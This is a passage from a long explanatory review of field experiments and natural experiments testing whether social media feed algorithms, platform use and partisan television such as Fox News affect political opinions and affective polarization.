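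Liu and colleagues ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 participants in total. One was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage, which divides Americans less strictly by party. In the first three, they sorted people into liberals, moderates and conservatives by their existing views on the issue. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

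Slanted recommendations made liberals' video choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative than balanced recommendations did, but opinions barely changed. The only significant effects on opinion, measured on a policy scale from 0 to 1, came from one of the two minimum wage experiments. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. Neither effect appeared in the same experiment with a different pool of participants, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

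Each of these experiments could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale. They also detected persuasion where the contrast was stronger. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole hypothesis by showing participants a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no additional effect on their views, although nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something.

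### Has the burden of proof shifted?

Liu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "the burden of proof for claims about algorithm-induced polarization has shifted." They reason that critics made sweeping claims about YouTube without testing its effect on opinions, and that a realistic test with thousands of people has now found no such effect. They also argue that 23 minutes of exposure should have been long enough to detect an effect. Comparable experiments published over a decade in the same journal, *PNAS*, had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of them changed people's attitudes.

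That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because persuasion experiments usually compare people who see a message with people who don't. Liu and colleagues compared people who saw videos on an issue with people who saw a slightly different mix of videos on the same issue. A slanted feed shifted viewers' choices by 6 to 12 percentage points, or less than one video in a session of at most five. We should expect such a small difference to have a small effect.

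Their conclusion is reasonable for the strong claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers. Anyone who still believes that should explain why experiments don't show it. The argument is weaker against the claim that recommendations have a small effect that builds up over years. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule that out. They had trouble recruiting enough people even for these experiments, and they warn that researchers may never be able to detect smaller effects under controlled conditions. If they are right, nobody can provide experimental proof of a slow effect, and the case for or against it has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

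### Which objections the data can answer

Nyhan and colleagues studied only one election, a bitter campaign in which few people may have been open to changing their minds. The other experiments partly address this limitation, because they took place in different years, several of them far from a presidential election, and none found a large effect of like-minded content. A bigger gap is that results from one political system may not carry over to another. In Türkiye, opposing media changed people's support for the ruling party, a larger effect than Levy found on opinions in the United States.

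Adults who have supported the same party for twenty years are hard to persuade in any direction. Neither Levy nor Nyhan and colleagues found clear differences by age, and the minimum wage videos had little effect even on people with moderate views. But all the participants were adults, so the experiments don't show how a like-minded feed affects a 15-year-old who is still forming political opinions.

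A stronger objection is that the experiment reduced like-minded content only partly. Facebook's change removed about 50 like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what people see there is political, so it probably removed three or four political ones. Like-minded sources still supplied more than a third of the feed. If the effect grows in proportion to the reduction, removing all like-minded posts would triple it. An effect of 0.03 SD would become 0.09 SD, and an effect of 0.1 SD, which the data can't exclude, would become 0.3 SD, or about eight thermometer points. Nobody has tested whether effects grow in that way, and a feed without like-minded friends would barely resemble Facebook.

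Researchers may also have changed the wrong thing, since changing sources would do little if hostile posts polarize people regardless of who sends them. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment removed only about one uncivil post a day. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) targeted hostile posts on X directly and moved feelings by about two points in ten days. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also distinguishes changing whose views people see from changing how much animosity they see.

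The longest experiments lasted about half a year. In Türkiye, a fall in affective polarization after four months had disappeared after seven, and among people who followed anti-government outlets, the shift in political views did not last another year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of choosing the posts in Americans' feeds, one of which added news from ideologically diverse outlets, for up to six months. On average, the five changes reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, about as much as Levy's offers did in two months. Neither result suggests that the effect keeps growing. Years of exposure from adolescence onwards could still work differently, but no experiment comes close to testing that.

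Most participants had used social media for years before anyone changed their feeds. If like-minded content had already made them more partisan, reducing it for three months might not reverse the effect. Nyhan and colleagues found that people who had joined Facebook more recently did not react differently, but few adults in 2020 were new to the site. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on shifted people's opinions, while turning it off had no comparable effect.

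The best evidence on this objection comes from Levy's offers of like-minded outlets, because they added reinforcing content instead of removing it. People in the control group saw about 23 posts from such outlets in two weeks, and people with an offer saw almost four times as many. They ended up little more hostile than the control group, and most of the difference between the two offer groups came from the opposing outlets making people less hostile. The comparison with the control group is less secure than Levy's main result because fewer people dropped out of the control group before the final survey. It also doesn't measure the effect of the first like-minded posts these people ever saw, which may have mattered more than the additional 64.

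## Field experiments that change or remove the feed algorithm

In experiments that change which sources people see, the algorithm still selects the rest of the feed. Other researchers have replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, reordered the posts it picked, or paid people to leave the platform.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The experiment on like-minded sources by Nyhan and colleagues was part of a larger partnership between Meta and outside academics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the partnership.

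In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to a chronological feed or to a control group that kept the algorithmic feed, from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and engaged less with the posts they saw. On Facebook, the chronological feed had a 15.2% higher share of political content than the algorithmic feed and a 68.8% higher share of content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

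Switching people to a chronological feed is an imprecise test of whether algorithms polarize them, because it changes several things at once and some of the changes may cancel out. Suppose someone used to see 200 posts a day, 20 of them political. With a chronological feed, the political share rises from 10% to 11.5%, but the person gets bored sooner and sees only 150 posts, so they see fewer political posts than before, about 17 a day.

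The same team also removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Resharing lets a story travel beyond the followers of the person who first posted it, so critics often blame it for viral falsehoods. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), people without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news afterwards, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

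In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger objects that nobody can repeat these experiments, because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since 2020. Instagram's feed became heavily algorithmic in 2021, under pressure from TikTok, so the Instagram experiment tested a milder algorithm than the one people complain about now.

### The emergency measures

While the experiment was running, Meta also changed the algorithmic feed that served as the control condition. After the election, it introduced temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes and point out that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

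Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues measured how often Facebook users saw links to trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the untrustworthy share of these views was about 24% lower than before. They argue that this drop could explain a considerable part of the difference between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, Guess and colleagues found about 59 in an algorithmic feed of the same length. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. But the drop began nearly six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, and allowing for that gives about 68. On these assumptions, Facebook's usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed,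 though by a smaller margin than the paper reported. This estimate is rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to unreliable websites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation.

The public knows little about what most of the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the January 6 attack. Facebook demoted posts that its systems flagged as possible hate speech or incitement, posts with keywords linked to voter fraud claims, and news from publishers with low quality scores. It also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. Meta ended the voter fraud measure on 30 November and several others in early December, then brought them back after 6 January. Some measures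 were off during the last weeks of the experiment, which makes it harder to say how much they mattered.

According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science*, which published the paper, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

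Bagchi and colleagues' objection mainly weakens the finding about misinformation, since they did not reanalyse political attitudes. It also limits what the null result on polarization can show. For part of the experiment, the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and removing Facebook's ordinary algorithm might have had a different effect. The measures that made the algorithm more cautious were also in place during Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, but there they applied to both the treatment and control groups.

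Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows about a future experiment could make its algorithm more responsible until the experiment ends. Researchers publish their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to announce changes to their algorithms.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. If the algorithm's main effect comes early and then lasts, removing it would change little. Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement.

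The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, 76% of whom were already using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, while 24% had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study therefore tested both turning the algorithm on, among people who started on the chronological feed, and turning it off, among people who started on the algorithmic feed. In each group, those who switched could be compared with those who stayed on their original feed.

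Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm were 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of policy priorities and opinions about current events, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. For example, about 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

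Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The estimated effect on the same index was 0.02 SD, if anything in the conservative direction. This experiment had three times as many participants as the other and was precise enough to rule out a shift back of more than roughly 0.03 SD.

Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty, which Gauthier and colleagues combined into one measure. The estimates were within 0.01 SD of zero for both switches.

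### Why switching it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by whom people followed. In 2023, X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and political activists, and it showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in follows of activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists.

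People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. If the algorithm had shown a user posts from ten activists and she had followed them, their posts would still appear in her chronological feed. Audits that use the chronological feed as a baseline can therefore understate the algorithm's influence.

The researchers checked this by comparing what participants would have seen on their chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on, with no comparable difference among people who had switched it off.

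The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed. The share following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, and it's unclear whether such a small rise could sustain a shift in opinion across the whole group.

The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as how much users wanted to control what they saw. The ideal experiment would switch the algorithm on for people who had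 never used it, but most of those people are not on social media.

The shift to the right came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference. If it is real, the algorithm mainly moved people who were already sympathetic to conservative views, which would widen the gap between the parties on policy. That resembles what the echo chamber theory predicts, although the algorithm also showed Democrats more conservative posts and made their feeds less one-sided.

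### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues kept the algorithm but changed how prominently one kind of post appeared. They built a browser extension that intercepts a user's "For You" feed on X, uses a language model to score the posts, and reorders them before the user sees them. This takes about three seconds and does not need X's permission.

The model checked each political post for eight things, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. During the first three days, before the feeds were changed, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile. These made up 10.6% of all the posts they saw.

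Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel seven-day experiments in the summer of 2024, which 1,256 people completed. In one, they pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched participants' politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did. Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

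Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. This makes it less likely that participants figured out what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly.

In survey questions placed inside the feed, people reported feeling less angry and less sad while reading when there were fewer hostile posts, and more so when there were more. By the end of the study, these effects on emotion had disappeared, but the change in feelings about the other party remained. Nobody measured how long that change lasted afterward, and most experimental reductions in partisan animosity fade within two weeks. Piccardi and colleagues point out that a platform could apply the new ranking all the time.

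They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The 2-point shift therefore applies to people who see a fair amount of politics on X and should be smaller for people who see less.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues used the same kind of browser extension on a larger scale. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce hostility, and a panel of experts chose three. Stray's team added two of its own, based on a Google tool that scores the tone of comments. The extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, starting in September and October 2024.

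| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a Republican taking a liberal position | −0.020 |
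| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Only the two largest effects, for "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", were statistically significant on their own. When Stray and colleagues pooled all five interventions, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it grows in two and a half years in the United States. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate is significant only at the looser 10% level. People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards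 their own.

Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change. Participants with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially those who got additional news or surprising political posts.

All five estimates point in the same direction, but this supports the pooled result less than five separate successes would, because every ranking was compared with the same control group. If that group became a little more hostile by chance, all five rankings would appear to work. Stray and colleagues had also planned to test ten main outcomes, so we would expect one false positive in about half of such studies even if none of the rankings did anything. The better reason to believe the result is that it is close to what Levy found when he offered people opposing news outlets, and has the same sign as Piccardi and colleagues' result.

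The team spent over $400,000 contacting more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the final survey in January 2025 received 3,739 responses. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who stayed for months may be more patient or more interested in research than the typical user, and the effect on other users is unknown.

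The extension also worked only on computers, while most social media use happens on phones. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, who were told to use X daily and only in the browser, spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X alone, although half of them spent less than about 19. The short time that Stray and colleagues' participants spent on the sites in the browser could be one reason why the effect was small.

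This experiment measured the effect on attitudes over a shorter period than the six months people often cite. By the final survey, most participants had used the new rankings for three to four months. The estimate also includes a survey from the week before the election, when three of the rankings had been running for about a month or less. Because it combines surveys from different times, the estimate can't show whether the effect was growing.

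### Leaving the platform

Instead of reordering the feed, other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts, which removes the algorithm, the posts and the rest of the platform.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD, the largest effect in any of these experiments. Most of the drop came from opinions on policy, and the change in affective polarization could have been due to chance. Those who left Facebook also knew less about the news.

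The 2020 version was much bigger, with more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users (SIEPR, *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some of them to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the vote (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). Staying off had little or no effect on their political views, their opinions of the other party or their beliefs about election fraud.

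Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) emphasises that leaving Facebook may have made people less likely to vote for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that it fits their finding that X's algorithm moved people to the right. This tentative agreement is worth following up, but Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different algorithms and owners.

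It isn't clear why the 2018 and 2020 results differ. The 2018 experiment was smaller, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The 2020 campaign may also have reached people so thoroughly through television, friends and family that leaving Facebook made little difference to what they heard.

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to stay off Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Afterwards, these people felt more negative about other ethnic groups than people who had kept using Facebook. The effect was concentrated among those whose offline surroundings were ethnically uniform, so Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from other groups.

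*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that deactivating Facebook in France had essentially no effect on how people felt about opposing parties, opposing ideologies or people with an immigrant background.

A deactivation experiment compares using Facebook with whatever people do instead, which differs between countries. People might become less hostile if they spend the free time with politically mixed colleagues, or more hostile if they spend it with relatives who all vote the same way. Brown and colleagues found that the typical American voter's neighbourhood is slightly more like-minded than the accounts they follow on Twitter, so leaving social media doesn't necessarily mean leaving an echo chamber.

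### The results side by side

| Experiment | Treatment | Time treated | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram | 3 months | Polarization and political attitudes | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | No reshared posts on Facebook | 3 months | Beliefs and opinions | None detected; news knowledge fell |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative |
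| | | | Affective polarization and party loyalty | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | The same two outcomes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.11 points warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | More hostile posts on X | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.48 points colder |
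| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 months by the final survey | Affective polarization | 0.027 SD lower; gap 1.5 points smaller |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2018 | Leaving Facebook | 4 weeks | Index of political polarization | 0.16 SD lower, mostly on policy |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Leaving Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | Political views and opinions of the other party | Little or none |
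| Asimovic and colleagues, Bosnia, 2019 | Leaving Facebook | 1 week | Feelings about other ethnic groups | More negative |

The thermometer results are not all on the same scale. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured the gap between the two parties. A person who cools equally towards both parties would count as more hostile in Piccardi and colleagues' data but show no change in Stray and colleagues' data.

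Experiments that removed the algorithm or the whole platform mostly found no change in how people feel about the other party. The experiments that did find a change altered which posts people saw, and the largest effect came from targeting hostile posts directly.

### Hostile posts and like-minded posts

The treatments were different enough that the result on hostile posts and the results of the Meta experiments can both be right, although Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says they appear to contradict each other.

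Part of the difference between the experiments is how many hostile posts they removed. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day before it started changing their feeds. If 10.6% were hostile, they saw about 17 hostile posts a day, and the treatment removed about 15. Nyhan and colleagues removed about 50 like-minded posts a day on Facebook, but only about one uncivil post. The comparison is approximate because the studies define "hostile" and "uncivil" differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

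Hostile posts also relate more directly to what the thermometer measures. A post claiming that the other party wants to destroy the country gives people a reason to dislike its supporters. A like-minded friend's post arguing for lower taxes might strengthen their opinion on taxes, but it gives them little reason to dislike people who disagree. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt colder towards the other party at the end of the study if more of the posts they saw expressed partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties or a biased view of political facts.

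Stray and colleagues' results offer a little more support. Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect, but moving hostile posts down as well did. The difference between these two rankings could be due to chance, though. Adding news without removing anything worked about as well as demoting hostile posts, which suggests that hostile content isn't the only thing that matters.

These results don't show that like-minded content is harmless. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. A typical participant got only about five of them a day, yet the effect was as large as that of removing most hostile posts from both sides. Hostility may be most persuasive when it comes from an ally, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

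An experiment could separate the effects of hostility and reinforcement by giving four groups additional posts that are either civil or hostile and from either their own side or the other side, with one combination per group. If hostility alone matters, the two groups shown hostile posts should become colder towards the other party, and the other two should not. If reinforcement alone matters, the two groups shown posts from their own side should change, whether the posts are civil or hostile. Nyhan and colleagues' results make the second pattern unlikely, at least for the amount of like-minded content they removed.

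The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. About 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X was political, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020. Demoting hostile posts on Facebook would probably have less effect than on X, since most people there see few of them.

### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials work well for outcomes that arise in each person independently, but badly for polarization, which emerges from people influencing one another.

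Trials that change the feed for only some users can miss effects that spread between friends. Suppose a new ranking lowers a person's hostility by 0.03 SD, and people also move half as far as their friends do on average. In a trial, the person's friends still have the old feed and don't change, so the researchers measure 0.03 SD. If the platform gives everyone the new ranking, the friends also become 0.03 SD less hostile, which lowers the person's hostility by another 0.015 SD. The friends then respond to that, and so on, until the total effect is 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.0075 + ... = 0.06 SD, twice what the trial found.

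The total effect of changing everyone's feed depends heavily on how much people influence each other. If friends had no influence, it would equal the trial's estimate, but if people's hostility shifted nine-tenths as far as their friends' did, it would be 0.3 SD, ten times that estimate. Nobody has measured this influence for hostility on social media, and a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't help, because its participants' friends would still have the old feed.

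People who post would also adapt if the ranking changed for everyone, which is the mechanism Clementson describes. Stray and colleagues think this could matter even more than the influence of friends, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. They also cite research suggesting that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content. For both reasons, they expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured.

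That is plausible, but the additional effects could also be in the opposite direction. If a platform hid hostile posts from everyone, the people who most enjoy them might move to a platform that didn't. Users whose feeds Stray and colleagues supplemented with news reported worse experiences, and a platform that made this change for all its users might lose them to a competitor. A trial can't detect this either, because its participants' friends are all still on the old platform.

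The same problem affects the null results. Guess and colleagues showed that a person who switches to a chronological feed does not become less polarized when everyone else keeps the algorithm. Their experiment provides very little evidence about a country in which nobody had ever had an algorithmic feed, because the politicians, news outlets and friends' posts there might be different.

Researchers could better measure influence between people by randomizing groups instead of individuals. A platform could change the feeds of whole cities or clusters of friends and keep the old ranking in others. If the difference between the two sets of groups were much larger than the difference between individuals in an ordinary trial, influence between people would explain it. The experiment would need many groups, because a hundred thousand people in ten cities provide only ten independent units. Friendships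 between people in different cities would also make the results harder to interpret.

Only the platforms can change or remove their feed algorithms at scale. Browser extensions let researchers run independent experiments, but they change feeds one volunteer at a time. Jackson reports that Meta had no research partnership for the 2024 election and had made it harder for academics to study its platforms.

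## Partisan television, internet access and long-run trends

The longest platform experiments changed people's feeds for about half a year. Partisan television and fast internet reached some places years before others, often for reasons that had little to do with local politics, so researchers can compare those places to look for effects that take years to build up.

### Fox News reaches some towns first

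Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative channel Fox News in October 1996. Each local cable company decided whether to carry it, and by November 2000 about 20% of American towns with cable had it. Availability depended heavily on which company served the town. AT&T, whose cable arm had signed an early deal with Fox, offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns with similar voters could therefore get Fox years apart, and which town got it first was close to random.

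DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News. Between 1988 and 1996, before Fox News could have had an effect, these towns had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns, which suggests that the channel did not simply go to places that were already becoming more Republican. The effect showed no sign of fading by 2004.

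However, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places counted in the original data as having no Fox in 2000 did have it. With better data, they put the effect at 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points, a little over half the original estimate. That is small, but applying the midpoint of 0.31 points to the third of Floridians whom DellaVigna and Kaplan thought Fox reached gives about 6,000 votes, and George W. Bush won the state by 537.

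### Channel numbers

Within a few years almost every cable system carried Fox, so too few towns lacked it to compare. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead, because people watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65. Cable systems often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox's number depended on when a system finished its negotiations and upgraded its equipment.

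If cable companies had given Fox lower channel numbers in places that already liked it, the comparison could not show Fox's effect. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's channel number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, how much its residents had donated to Republicans, or how much Fox local satellite subscribers watched. Satellite channel numbers are the same nationwide, so if people in low-number areas had simply liked Fox more, satellite subscribers there would have watched more of it.

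A one-standard-deviation improvement in Fox News's channel position led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among those who watched more as a result, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.3 percentage points. The same increase in viewing of MSNBC, a more liberal channel, had no detectable effect, but that estimate is imprecise.

The average person watched about an hour of Fox a week, 24 times as much as those extra minutes. Multiplying their effect by 24 would give about 7 points. Martin and Yurukoglu used a more careful model in which people choose what to watch and their views then drift towards the channels they chose. They estimated that removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved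 to the right.

The 6.34-point estimate is much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate. It depends on the model and on the assumption that the effect on people who watch a little more because of a channel number also holds for people who watch for hours.

### Winning votes or hardening partisans

Votes are a poor way to detect whether partisans' views have hardened. A loyal Republican who comes to despise Democrats after four years of watching Fox still casts one Republican vote. A study of election results can only detect people who switched sides or who voted when they would otherwise have stayed home.

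With that limitation, both studies suggest that Fox mainly affected people who were not already reliable Republican voters. DellaVigna and Kaplan found smaller effects in Republican districts. They also found that Fox raised turnout mostly in Democratic districts, and they suspect its main effect was to bring out people there who would not otherwise have voted. If those people already leaned right, this is partly reinforcement. The evidence is less consistent on turnout than on vote share.

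Their estimates of how many viewers Fox won over range from 3% to 28% of those who were not already Republicans. Most of the variation comes from how they define a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least half an hour of it in a diary. The smaller audience gives a higher estimate because the same number of votes is divided by fewer viewers.

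Martin and Yurukoglu's model estimates how much three extra minutes of Fox a week would raise a person's chance of voting Republican. The table gives the estimates for different kinds of voter, in percentage points.

| Voter | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Democrat | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Centrist | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Typical Republican | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The pattern follows partly from the model's assumption that viewers drift towards a channel's position, because those who already hold that position would not move.

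Persuasion doesn't necessarily polarize a country. If Fox News pulled everyone to the right by the same amount, Americans would be more conservative but no further apart. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years. When viewers preferred channels close to their own views (selective exposure), the distribution of opinion went from a single peak to separate peaks on the left and right, and a measure of polarization rose by about 2.5%. Without that preference, the distribution kept roughly one peak and shifted to the right as a whole.

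It is less clear how much of the real increase in polarization this explains. Martin and Yurukoglu attribute all of the rise in Americans' policy polarization to cable news in one part of their paper and about two-thirds of it in another. The simulated rise was 0.0066 on their measure, while polarization in survey answers rose by about 0.0042 a decade. The survey trend is so small and uncertain that it could be zero, so neither estimate means much. The model also covers only policy views, not hostility between the parties.

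### Who watches partisan television

Partisan television can't have much effect if almost nobody watches it, or if its viewers are all committed partisans who also follow other news. *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) links viewing records from Nielsen panels, cable boxes and smart televisions to voter registration files or survey answers, so that it doesn't have to rely on people's memories of what they watched.

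About 15% of Americans watched more than eight hours of Fox, CNN or MSNBC a month, or roughly half an hour on four nights a week. Over half of the audience were weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party. Most viewers watched only one partisan channel and stayed with it over time.

*Love Fox?* (Lempinen, 2023), a Berkeley news release on an earlier version of the study, reports that only 13% of registered Republicans who watched more than eight hours of Fox a month also watched at least an hour of national broadcast news. Among Democrats who watched as much CNN and MSNBC, 36% did. Fewer than 10% of either group watched four hours of the other side's channels.

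People can watch only one partisan channel without being in an echo chamber. A moderate Democrat who watches only Fox has a very one-sided news diet, but the views he hears are not his own. Broockman and Kalla think that people often start watching for reasons other than politics, such as an engaging host, and then form a habit. The risk for such viewers is that the channel persuades them, and an echo chamber may develop only as their views move closer to the channel's.

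Dolan (2025) notes in *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought* that some of the data describe households rather than individuals. If a Republican watches Fox every night and his Democratic wife never does, the records might count her as a Democrat who watches Fox, which would make the audience look more politically mixed than it is. The data also leave out radio, websites and print, so some viewers may get other views from those sources.

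### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla also tested what happens when people with such one-sided viewing habits watch an opposing network. They used smart television records to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC. They recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for money and paid about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to do so from 31 August to 25 September 2020.

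*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes on the programmes, and they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

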